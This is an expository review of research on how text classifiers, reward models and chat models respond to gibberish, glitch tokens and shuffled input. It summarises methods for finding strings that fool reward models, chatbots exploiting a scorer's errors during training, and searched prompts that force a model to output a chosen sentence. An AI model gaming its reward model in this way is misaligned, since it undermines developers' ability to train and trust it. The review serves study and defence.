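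Often the original order can also be recovered from the words alone. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) used the language model GPT-2 to find the most probable order for a set of words. When they scrambled the last seven tokens of a passage, GPT-2 ranked the true order first among the 5,040 possibilities 83% of the time. They then tested BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, on MNLI. Its accuracy was 83.7% on normal text, 65.5% on randomly ordered text and 79.4% on text that GPT-2 had put back in a likely order. The shuffled words therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, although BERT could not use all of it without the reordering. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) reports that newer models often explain a scrambled fixed expression correctly while failing to restore its exact order.

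In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on shuffled text and tested it on normal sentences. It scored 84.6% on MNLI and 92.0% on SST-2, compared with 87.3% and 94.0% after normal training. They conclude that the models rely on accidental clues in the datasets. However, a network could also learn real relations between words, such as that a dog is an animal, from shuffled sentences. The experiment shows that word order adds little on these tests, but it does not distinguish between these explanations.

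People do badly on the same material. When Gupta and colleagues asked crowd workers to try to reconstruct transformed MNLI inputs and then label them, the workers were right 35% of the time, compared with 77% for the originals. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) reports that two experts scored 58% and 38% on 200 shuffled pairs. Sinha and colleagues had picked only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so comparing the experts with RoBERTa is unfair to the experts. The first expert's score suggests that a careful reader can extract some evidence from shuffled sentences.

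Some confidence is therefore warranted, but much less than the classifiers had. If 95% confidence were justified, about 95% of the labels would be right. Sinha and colleagues shuffled both sentences of each pair 100 times, and RoBERTa-large correctly labelled 70.7% of the shuffled versions of pairs that it had originally labelled correctly. When the pairs it originally got wrong are included, its accuracy on shuffled MNLI text works out at roughly 67%, close to BERT's 65.5%, so a confidence of about two thirds would be justified. The gap between this and 95% is approximate, because the 95% comes from a smaller RoBERTa with only the hypothesis shuffled.

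The table's row for repeated words avoids that problem because all its figures are for one model and one set of inputs. RoBERTa kept 49.7% of its labels, and 12.7% of its original labels had been wrong. Even if all of those errors had been corrected, its accuracy could not have exceeded 62.4%, yet its average confidence was 90.5%.

### Cutting a question down to one word

Three years earlier, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed words instead of rearranging them. Their method repeatedly deletes the word that contributes least to the model's answer, for as long as the answer stays the same. It follows several promising sequences of deletions at once to make the result as short as possible.

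They applied it to three models from before BERT. One answered questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), one labelled SNLI pairs and one answered questions about pictures (VQA). What remained averaged 2.3 words for SQuAD questions, 1.5 for SNLI hypotheses and 2.3 for VQA questions. The SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 78% to 91%. On average, though, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

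Shortening the questions reduced human accuracy from 81% to 32% on SQuAD and from 76% to 41% on VQA. People showed little consistent preference between the shortened texts and texts with the same number of words removed at random.

The SQuAD model still had the whole paragraph, so it may have guessed which phrase a question would most likely be about. In one SNLI example, however, the evidence left in the input is a poor explanation for the model's answer. The premise described a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and only the word "dancing" remained of the hypothesis. The model still gave "contradiction" a probability of 71%, although "dancing" agrees with the premise.

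These inputs come from a search, so they do not show how often a random one-word question would get a confident answer. But they are not specific to one network. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 shortened SNLI inputs to a model with a different design, it chose the same label for 81.3% of them.

### Why better calibration did not help

A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are right. Gupta and colleagues tried three standard ways to improve calibration. Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less extreme probabilities. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already labels well. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a constant after training. On MNLI, these methods reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.11 to between 0.05 and 0.09. But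 the share of labels that stayed the same when the word order changed fell only slightly, from 82.4% to between 80.4% and 81.9%.

Calibration uses normal text, so it corrects the average confidence there but doesn't make the network treat a scrambled sentence differently from an intact one. Suppose a normal pair has scores of 6, 0 and 0 for the three labels, and a scrambled pair has 5.5, 0 and 0. The confidences are 99.5% and 99.2%. Dividing the scores by 3.2, about the value that Gupta and colleagues found best for MNLI, lowers the confidences to 77% and 74%, but the top label is the same and the two inputs are still hard to tell apart.

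### Teaching a classifier to reject gibberish

Gupta and colleagues then compared three remedies. The simplest rejects an input if the calibrated confidence is below a threshold. The second retrains the network to give gibberish high *entropy*, meaning probability spread evenly over the labels, and then applies a threshold. The third adds an "invalid" label and trains the network to use it for gibberish.

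| Dataset | Threshold alone | Entropy training and threshold | "Invalid" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 58.0% | 89.2% | 97.1% |
| SNLI | 54.7% | 93.5% | 98.4% |
| QQP | 29.2% | 88.7% | 95.2% |
| MRPC | 36.8% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| SST-2 | 35.8% | 95.4% | 96.4% |

*Share of invalid inputs caught, from Gupta and colleagues.*

The threshold did badly because confidence on normal and meaningless text overlapped so much. It also reduced accuracy on normal MNLI pairs the most, from 87.3% to 83.4%. Accuracy was 86.1% with entropy training and 85.4% with the extra label.

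The high catch rates apply to kinds of gibberish that the network had seen in training. When Gupta and colleagues trained the "invalid" label on shuffled text alone, the network caught over 99% of reversed and alphabetically sorted text, but only 49% of text with random replacements and 33% of text with dropped words. A network trained on copied and sorted text caught 1% of the text with random replacements. The ImageNet network that learned to recognise one style of fooling image had a similar weakness.

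An "invalid" label need not cause many false alarms. In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) trained models to apply this label to text in which single words, pairs or triples had been rearranged. On tests of question answering, inference and grammar, the models flagged between 92% and 100% of rearranged text and between 0.1% and 3.2% of normal text. The test text was rearranged in the same ways as the training text, so these figures do not measure how well the models would detect other gibberish.

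Entropy training can work without a threshold. Sinha and colleagues added one shuffled version of each MNLI pair to RoBERTa's training and rewarded the model for spreading its probabilities evenly across the labels on it. Before this training, RoBERTa gave the right label to at least one of 100 shuffled versions for 98.4% of test pairs. Random guessing would also almost always produce at least one right label in 100 attempts, so that figure is less alarming than it sounds. After the training, the figure fell to 32.8%, about the score a model would get by giving every shuffled pair the same label. Accuracy on normal pairs did not fall.

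The choice of training examples also matters. Feng and colleagues trained a model to give high-entropy predictions on the fragments their search had found. The shortest SQuAD questions that preserved the model's answer then grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and people found them easier to answer. Training on randomly shortened questions had no such effect.

Large language models can also serve as classifiers, and some are too confident about text that fits none of their labels. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) gave four models descriptions of symptoms that belonged to none of six categories. The entropy of the models' label probabilities was only 1.0 to 2.1 bits, compared with 2.58 bits for an even spread over six labels. The study left out nonsense as "trivial to flag", but RoBERTa's results with a plain threshold suggest that nonsense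 is not always easy to flag.

### Reward models and searched gibberish

Developers usually train a reward model to give the higher score to whichever of two replies people preferred. Only the difference between two scores has a direct meaning. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. The model assigns a score to anything in the right format. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports the scores for every token in the vocabulary, including scraps of code and control tokens, as a reply to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word.

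Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, tested two reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama-based model had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. The researchers compared random 2,048-token strings with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts. They also trained another language model to produce high-scoring gibberish by trial and error, using only the reward model's scores. Two versions of this search each produced 800 strings per reward model.

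| Reply | Llama-based model: average score | Scored above GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based model: average score | Scored above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answer | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Search, first version | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Search, second version | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

*From Zhang and colleagues.*

Both reward models therefore handled random gibberish well, but the search made them fail. At the start of the second search on the Llama-based model, the gibberish scored −18.15 on average, and only 1.1% of the strings beat GPT-5's answers. By the end, the gibberish averaged 26.3 points more than the answers. Under the formula, that gap implies a probability of about four in a trillion that people would prefer the real answer. For one prompt, which asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her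 dog, the winning reply consisted of repeated programming terms and pieces of several languages.

These strings would be a serious problem if ordinary chatbot training drifted towards them. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of training with human feedback, notes that a chatbot can learn to exploit a reward model's errors and produce nonsensical text. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original model, the one training started from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the penalty for each token as a constant, β, times the difference between the log probabilities that the new and original models assign to that token.

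Zhang and colleagues switched off this penalty, which could have been very large. If the new model gives a token a probability near 1 and the original gave it one in a million, the log probabilities differ by 13.8. Over 2,048 such tokens, with β at 0.01, the penalty is about 283 points, more than ten times what the gibberish gained over GPT-5's answers. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can prefer gibberish, but not that normal training would produce it.

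The penalty is not a complete defence, because a chatbot can also exploit a scorer with replies that stay close to ordinary text. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a chatbot on another language model's scores and tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. At every weight, a stronger judge found similar exploitation of the scorer's errors.

### Comparison with fooling images

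The reward-model results are the closest match to fooling images. In both cases, a search finds inputs that mean nothing to people but get a stronger response than real examples. Random input has less effect on reward models than on image classifiers, perhaps partly because a classifier has to divide a fixed total of probability among its classes even on noise, whereas a reward model can give any reply a very low score.

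The searched inputs may also differ in structure. Removing some of the repeated motifs from fooling images left most of their effect on AlexNet intact. But when Zhang and colleagues shortened the strings from their first search on the Llama-based model from 2,048 to 1,792 tokens, the average score fell from above 30 to about 7. This may be because the search optimised the complete strings, and shorter ones never had to score well.

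RoBERTa's confidence fell less on scrambled sentences than the CIFAR-10 image classifier's did on random noise, but the parallel is less exact because the scrambled sentences kept much of the evidence for their labels, while the noise contained no object. The proper counterpart of noise would be wholly random tokens, which none of these text-classifier studies used. The nearest test replaced half the words with random tokens but kept the half that mattered most to RoBERTa's decision, and RoBERTa was still 94.8% confident.

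## What happens inside a text-generating model given meaningless tokens

A language model processes random tokens in the same steps as a sentence. It first looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector. Several dozen layers then update these vectors, and a token's vector at a given layer is called its *hidden state*. In a transformer, the most common design, each layer has two parts. *Attention* brings in information from earlier positions, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately. The hidden state at the last position determines the scores for the next token. Problems can start with the embeddings, because training barely changed those of some vocabulary entries.

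### Tokens that training left out

Developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, sometimes from a different collection of text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. A string that occurs thousands of times in that collection can become a single token. If the training text omits the pages that contained the string, the result is an *under-trained token*, one that almost never appears in training and that the model learns little about.

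Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found such tokens by accident while sorting the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models, into clusters and looking up the token nearest each cluster's centre. The same odd strings kept appearing, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". In GPT-J, these tokens were very close to the average embedding. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.063 away from it, compared with about 1.0 for a typical token. Many of the strings looked like text from online shops' internal pages, Reddit threads and game logs, which the developers may have excluded from the more carefully selected training text.

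When Rumbelow and Watkins asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat these strings, it often failed. It turned "SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute", answered some requests with "I can't hear you", and responded to "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk." They then tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and found 374 that caused problems. Of these, 241 were mostly fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed as "physics". The other 133, about 0.3% of the vocabulary, made the models stall or produce something unrelated.

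The same prompt sometimes got different replies even at temperature 0, when the system should always choose the most probable token. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the model was so uncertain that its top scores were nearly equal, so tiny rounding errors could change the choice. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) later found evidence of greater uncertainty in *GlitchMiner*. In all ten models they tested, the next-token distribution had a higher average entropy when the model had to repeat a "glitch token", their name for a token it fails to repeat. This partly follows from the definition, since a model that repeats a token correctly has usually given it most of the probability. There are also exceptions to the average. ChatGPT reliably produced "distribute" over many attempts, which suggests that it gave the wrong word a high probability.

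### Finding and counting them

Testing every token with prompts is slow, so researchers first use the embeddings to find tokens that may be under-trained. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) selects tokens whose vectors have an unusual length or direction, then tests each one with a prompt that repeats it several times. The model gives a normal token a high probability of appearing again, but gives an under-trained one less than 1%.

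No single sign identifies odd tokens in every model. In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found that the odd tokens of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, tended to be as far as possible from the average embedding. Common words such as "It" and "That" were closest to it.

In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) search for glitch tokens by using the fact that these tokens tend to lie near each other. Their tool, GlitchHunter, links each token to its nearest neighbours, divides the resulting network into clusters and tests a sample from each. It keeps the clusters that contain glitch tokens and repeats the process within them. On eight open models, it found 63% of the glitch tokens on average.

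GlitchMiner instead searches for tokens with high entropy, meaning those that leave the model most uncertain. It starts from one token, uses the slope of the entropy to estimate which of the 32 nearest tokens would have the highest entropy, and tests the eight most promising. The one with the highest measured entropy becomes the next starting point. Wu and colleagues found that an average of 93 of the first 2,000 tokens proposed by GlitchHunter were glitch tokens, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's method and 980 for GlitchMiner.

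How common these tokens are depends on the test. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024) asked one model to repeat every token in its vocabulary. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters.

| Study | Which tokens count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Unusual embedding, and a probability below 1% after repetition | Typically 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary |
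| Li and colleagues | Failure to repeat, spell or measure the token | 7,895 of 182,517 entries, from seven models with three vocabularies |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failure to repeat the token after one prompt | 6,425 of 32,000 entries in Llama-2-7B-chat |
| Tang and colleagues | Failure to repeat, spell or measure the token | 11.9% to 19.5% of each vocabulary |

The broader tests flag many tokens that are not rare. The glitch tokens that Li and colleagues catalogued, which include "doesn" and the German word "wurden", made up more than 2% of the text in three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. A model can miscount the letters of a word it has been trained on extensively, so failing a letter-counting test is weak evidence that a token is under-trained.

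If 0.1% to 1% of the tokens in a model's vocabulary are under-trained, a string of 20 tokens drawn at random has a 2% to 18% chance of containing at least one of them, and a string of 100 has a 10% to 63% chance. A strange reply to random tokens may therefore come from a single under-trained token rather than from the string's lack of meaning.

In Li and colleagues' tests, models' answers rarely indicated that they could not repeat a token. When GPT-4 failed to repeat one, its output was random characters in 72% of cases, a repetition of the question or a request for clarification in 24%, and a statement that it could not do the task in only 1%. However, the prompts discouraged such statements by starting the model's answer with "Of course! Here is the repeated string".

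### Repairing glitch tokens

The simplest repair is to delete the merge rule that creates a glitch token, so that the model receives shorter pieces instead. Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B. It fixed 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens, respectively, but broke so many normal tokens that total failures rose. For example, the tokenizer builds the normal token "Infrastructure" from "rastructure", so deleting the rule for "rastructure" also removes "Infrastructure".

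GlitchPatch, their October 2026 method, leaves the vocabulary unchanged. For each glitch token, it searches for ways to split the same characters into normal tokens and tests the best candidates with prompts. It stores the successful replacements in a table and substitutes them when the glitch token appears in a user's text. Given the single token "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, the model described a game about building forts. After the substitution, it described the library.

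Earlier repairs work inside the model. GlitchProber moves a glitch token's internal values towards the normal range, GlitchEdit changes its embedding, and GlitchCleaner adds a small trained component. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, GlitchProber fixed 25% of glitch tokens, GlitchEdit 58%, GlitchCleaner 71% and GlitchPatch 85%. Zhang and colleagues had reported 50% for GlitchProber on other models.

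Shorter pieces also make spelling and counting easier, so part of GlitchPatch's success may be unrelated to under-training. But it fixed 82% of the tokens that failed the repetition test, so the model could handle most of these strings when it received them through different embeddings. This suggests that the fault usually lies in the vocabulary entry. The problem persists in newer systems, and Tang and colleagues cite public reports of similar behaviour in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

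### How the disturbance spreads through the layers

Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-chat 6,425 prompts with glitch tokens and as many with normal tokens, and recorded the attention weights and the MLPs' internal values at every layer. The MLP values clustered tightly for normal tokens but were scattered for glitch tokens. The two groups differed most in layers 19 to 31, close to the output.

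In Qwen-7B-Chat, the recorded attention weights fell mostly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. An attention weight is the share of a position's attention that goes to one earlier position, so a value near 1 means the position takes nearly all its information from that earlier one.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a small disturbance grows as it passes through the network. Part of the pattern could instead come from how they chose the glitch tokens, which were ones the model failed to repeat. Late layers prepare the next token, so they would differ between correct and incorrect answers whatever caused the error.

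These measurements concern defective embeddings. A string of random but well-trained tokens is different, because each embedding is normal and only the combination is strange.

### Why the output scores have a limit

According to the theorem about ReLU image classifiers, confidence approaches 1 as an input is multiplied by ever larger numbers. Text can't be scaled this way, because a user who types "playground" has no way to multiply that token by 50. With a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length, the number of possible inputs is enormous but finite. A researcher could bypass the vocabulary and multiply the embeddings directly, but would then meet a second limit at the end of the network.

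That limit comes from normalisation, which here rescales the final vector just before the model computes its scores. A common version, RMSNorm, divides every entry by the square root of the average of the squared entries. For the vector (3, 1, −1, 1), the squares average 3, so RMSNorm divides by 1.73 and gives (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58). A vector a hundred times longer, (300, 100, −100, 100), gives the same result.

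The bound on the scores follows in three steps:

1. Before normalisation, a vector with d entries has a length of √d times the root of its average square. Dividing by that root leaves a length of √d, whatever the input was. In practice it is very slightly less, because the formula includes a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
2. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. If the largest of these weights has size g, the length is now at most g√d.
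3. The score of token i is the dot product of this vector with the token's output vector, wᵢ. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so the score lies between −‖wᵢ‖g√d and ‖wᵢ‖g√d.

Some models also add a fixed vector before the third step, which raises the bound by a constant. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes the same limit geometrically. Normalisation puts every final vector on a sphere, and the last multiplication stretches the sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. Almost all widely used language models have a normalisation layer like this. Each model has its own ellipse, so the researchers could tell which of several open models had produced a set of probabilities. The ellipse does not help to detect gibberish, because the scores for meaningful and meaningless prompts lie on the same surface.

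The bound still allows near-certain predictions. Suppose the final vector has 4,096 entries, the largest weight is 1 and each output vector has length 1. The scores can then range from −64 to 64, so two of them can differ by as much as 128. A far smaller gap is enough for near certainty. If the top score exceeds all the others by Δ, and the others are equal, the top token's probability in a vocabulary of V tokens is 1 / (1 + (V − 1)e^(−Δ)).

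| Gap between the top score and all others | Probability of the top token (V = 128,000) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15% |
| 12 | 56% |
| 15 | 96% |
| 20 | 99.97% |

These are the lowest probabilities possible for each gap, because any token that scored below the runner-up would take a smaller share.

In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) trained small networks to fit simple curves and then gave them inputs far outside the training range. The outputs of plain ReLU networks kept growing linearly, but those of networks with even one normalisation layer soon levelled off. Ziomek and colleagues also proved that the expected output of an infinitely wide, fully trained network with such a layer stays bounded. Language models have finite width and a different design, so the proof does not cover them directly, but the three steps above do not depend on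 width.

For a language model, the bound depends on learned weights, which can become large during training. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) discusses training runs in which the output scores grow too large. One remedy, z-loss, adds a penalty based on the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Another subtracts the average output vector from every token's output vector, which keeps the average score at zero. Large scores do not necessarily mean high confidence, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

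Normalisation may also remove a sign of unfamiliar input. In the image classifiers that drifted towards a constant guess, such input produced a weak internal signal. A language model's final normalisation rescales a short vector to the standard length, so only the vector's direction can flatten the scores.

### Next-token probabilities after a meaningless prompt

Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, measured how uneven next-token distributions are when the prompt contains little or no meaning. The measure, *entropic deviation* (ED), compares the entropy H of a distribution with the highest value it could have:

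ED = 1 − H / log V

Here H is the entropy, minus the sum of p log p over all V tokens in the vocabulary. ED is 0 if every token is equally likely and 1 if a single token has all the probability. In a vocabulary of 128,000, a distribution spread evenly over 1,000 tokens has an entropy of 6.91 and an ED of 0.41.

Hryszko had each model continue every prompt for about 500 tokens and averaged the ED over all of them. The main tests covered three transformers with chat training (Gemma-2 27B, Qwen-2.5 32B and Llama-3.3 70B) and Mamba2, which has a different design and no chat training. The meaningful prompts were pieces of code and passages from encyclopedias, news and fiction.

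| Prompt | Average ED, three transformers | Average ED, Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful text or code | 0.338 | 0.670 |
| Empty | 0.314 | 0.704 |
| A stub such as "The" | 0.312 | 0.659 |
| An instruction to be random | 0.308 | 0.665 |
| Nonsense syllables | 0.286 | 0.535 |
| Random characters | 0.268 | 0.540 |

According to the paper's abstract, transformers keep 88% to 93% of their unevenness when the prompt is "semantically neutral". In the detailed results, the figures are 86.8% to 89.0% for the three transformers and 92.6% for Mamba2. These averages include two kinds of prompt that a reader can understand, the stubs and the instructions to be random. The transformers kept 79% for random characters alone and 85% for nonsense syllables, so meaningless prompts flattened the distributions only moderately.

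The flattening could be larger at the start of a reply than on average, because most of the 500 measurements come after the first few tokens, when the model is continuing its own text as well as the prompt. If a model starts a fluent paragraph after a nonsense prompt, that paragraph will largely determine the average.

ED is also a poor measure of a model's confidence in its top token. In natural language, the second most common word appears roughly half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Hryszko suggests comparing the results with such a distribution but does not calculate its ED. For 150,000 tokens, it is 0.31, about the same as the transformers' average after an empty prompt. A model that ignored its input and guessed by word frequency would score as high while giving its top token a probability of only 8%. A distribution that gives one token 37% and spreads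 the rest evenly over the others has the same ED.

A deeper problem with the transformer figures is that ED varies implausibly widely within a single reply, with an average standard deviation of 0.44. For a quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.338, the largest possible standard deviation is 0.47, which requires every value to be exactly 0 or 1. A value of 0.44 therefore implies that most distributions were either almost perfectly even or concentrated almost entirely on one token. A model that regularly gives all 128,000 tokens about the same probability cannot produce fluent text.

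Temperature had almost no effect on the transformers' ED either, although raising it normally flattens a distribution, as it did for Mamba2. A fault in recording the scores could explain both odd results. Until someone repeats the transformer measurements, they are weak evidence about how confident transformers are after gibberish. Mamba2's figures look more plausible, but they come from one small model.

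### Copying random sequences

High confidence is justified for some predictions on meaningless input. For example, a prompt might consist of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens. During the first block, no model can predict the next token better than chance, which is one in 128,000 for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Once the second block has begun to repeat the first, the next token is easy to predict, even though the sequence still means nothing.

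Transformers learn to do this with attention heads called *induction heads*. Suppose the prompt is "ucht Vel playground 1990 ucht Vel", with each word a single token. In an earlier layer, one attention head adds to each position a record of the token before it, so the position of "playground" records that it followed "Vel". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Vel" attends to the position with that record and raises the score of "playground" as the next token. The mechanism only matches tokens, so it works on random strings as well as on names or quotations.

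Rumbelow and Watkins's follow-up shows that even older models copy nonsense well. Each prompt contained three examples of a string followed by an identical copy, then a new string for the model to copy. The researchers used 100 English words, 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits, and 85 of their odd tokens.

| Model | English words | Nonsense strings | Odd tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 82% | 89% | 21% |
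| GPT-2 XL | 98% | 94% | 51% |
| GPT-J | 100% | 100% | 20% |

*Share copied correctly, from Rumbelow and Watkins.*

GPT-2 small copied nonsense slightly more often than words, so lack of meaning did not prevent copying. Under-trained tokens were much harder to copy, probably because copying requires the network to distinguish one token from another. In GPT-J, dozens of the odd tokens lay within 0.07 of the average embedding, so any two of them were at most 0.14 apart. A typical token is about 1.0 from the average. GPT-2 XL, whose odd tokens lay far from the average, copied about half of them. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that closeness to the average makes copying harder, but three models are too few to confirm this.

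These are success rates, not probabilities, but Land and Bartolo's check for under-trained tokens gives some evidence about confidence. The check works only because a normal token gets a high probability after a prompt has repeated it, whether or not the repetition makes sense. When an image classifier is shown static, none of its labels is correct, but a language model's 99% probability for the next token in the middle of gibberish could be either a baseless guess or a correct prediction that the gibberish will repeat.

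## How chat models reply to unreadable and nonsensical messages

A chat model's whole reply is a better indication than its next-token probabilities of whether it has mistaken a meaningless message for a meaningful one. The reply may state that the message makes no sense, offer a guess at its meaning, or answer a question that the message doesn't contain. The type of reply depends heavily on what is wrong with the message.

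### Random strings

*Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) mentions in passing, without giving a count, that chat models of the time usually responded to random tokens by saying that the question did not make sense. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measured a more specific failure, in which a model replies to a random string with at least 20,000 tokens.

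The RareTrap method makes strings from the vocabulary of a chosen language model, which need not be the one under test. It draws 200 random numbers, converts them into 40 points among that model's token embeddings and takes the token nearest to each point. The resulting string is a short jumble of characters from several scripts, with no recognisable request.

If at least a tenth of the first 200 strings lead to runaway replies, RareTrap uses that share as its estimate of the probability that a random string will do so. Otherwise, it works in stages. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the longest tenth of 1,000 replies had at least 1,425 tokens each. RareTrap took the strings that led to those replies and generated variants that also led to replies of at least 1,425 tokens. In the resulting set, 18.2% of the strings led to replies that reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability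 for a random string is 0.1 × 0.182, or 1.8%.

| Model | Strings from Qwen3-0.6B's vocabulary | Strings from the model's own vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0% | 35.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 30.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.6% | 0.4% |
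| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | – |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.9% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B | 0.1% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03% | – |

*Estimated share of random strings that lead to at least 20,000 tokens, from Eshra and colleagues.*

Most models usually stop much sooner. GPT-OSS-20B's median reply to the Qwen strings was about 330 tokens long, and nine in ten of Qwen3-14B's replies were shorter than that.

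The runaway replies that Eshra and colleagues quote often start well. Qwen3.5-9B drafted a reply telling the user that the text was unreadable and politely asking them to send it again. It labelled the draft final, then kept revising and re-announcing it until it reached the token limit. A DeepSeek model wrote "I'm confused" and that it needed to stop, then continued for another 18,000 tokens. Mistral-7B invented a user who wanted an overview of American history, then wrote one. OLMo-3-7B correctly described the string as apparently encoded text, then filled the rest of its reply with repeated symbols, ending in a long run of lion emoji. Eshra and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they do not show how common each pattern is.

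A user may see none of this reasoning. One Nemotron-3.5 reply contained more than 14,000 tokens of mostly repetitive reasoning, followed by a short, sensible request for clarification. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's runaway replies, hidden reasoning used up the whole token limit, leaving no visible answer.

Many of these replies express doubt, but once a reply starts repeating itself, the next token is probably close to certain, because the model can predict it by copying earlier text.

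Some of the looping may come from the test settings. The open models always picked the most probable next token, so no random choice could break a loop. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, had to abandon this setting for the reasoning model MiniMax-M2.7 because the model never finished reasoning in trial runs. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used their providers' normal random sampling, and both had low rates. However, Claude's figure includes the 73% of strings that the provider's safety filter blocked. Among those that got through, the rate would be about 0.12%.

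The source of the strings also affects the rate. When the strings came from each model's own vocabulary instead of Qwen3-0.6B's, Nemotron-Nano's rate rose from 0.9% to 54.5%, but Mistral's fell from 9.0% to 1.9%. Some of the highest rates may arise because RareTrap picks points around the average embedding, where some models' under-trained tokens lie. Eshra and colleagues warn that the figures compare models under fixed conditions and do not estimate how often runaway replies occur in real use.

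### Where the default reply comes from

The drift towards a best constant guess that Kang and colleagues found in image classifiers would also explain why chat models tend to give a stock reply to random strings. If a message contains almost nothing the model can use, the reply depends mainly on which replies training favoured for such messages.

If the people who wrote or rated example replies preferred "Could you rephrase that?" to a wild guess, the model's default reply would become a request for clarification. If training rewarded a full answer to every message, the default would more likely be a reply about an invented topic.

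Cherepanova and Zou give examples of both kinds of reply. LLaMA 2 7B, a chat model from 2023, described one unreadable string as "a cryptic message" and offered to interpret it. Vicuna-7B, another 2023 chat model, answered a different string with an article about cleaning services. Both strings came from failed searches for a particular effect. Two examples are too few to characterise the models, but they show that a default reply does not always indicate confusion.

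A default of this kind explains the start of a reply better than the end. A language model finishes a reply by predicting a special end marker, and it can fail to do so even after writing an appropriate answer, as Qwen3.5-9B did. An image classifier doesn't have this problem because it produces its output in one step.

### Optimised gibberish

A search can find strings that make a model write a sentence chosen in advance instead of its default reply. Cherepanova and Zou collected 600 harmless target sentences from Wikipedia articles, news headlines and corporate emails. For each, they searched for a 20-token prompt that would make a model write exactly that sentence. One successful prompt contained "Azchts", "Wikipedia", "Ball" and scraps of code. It made Vicuna-7B reproduce a sentence about the footballer Marouane Chamakh word for word.

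| Source of the target sentences | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 66% | 71% | 40% | 30% |
| News headlines | 40% | 44% | 29% | 13% |
| Emails | 35% | 35% | 20% | 13% |

*Share of searches that produced the exact target, from Cherepanova and Zou.*

The search succeeded much more often on short targets. For targets of up to 10 tokens, it succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on LLaMA 2 7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates were below 20% and 10%, respectively. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the prompt mainly influences the first few tokens of the reply, after which the model increasingly continues its own text. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised LLaMA 2 7B's success rate on Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67%.

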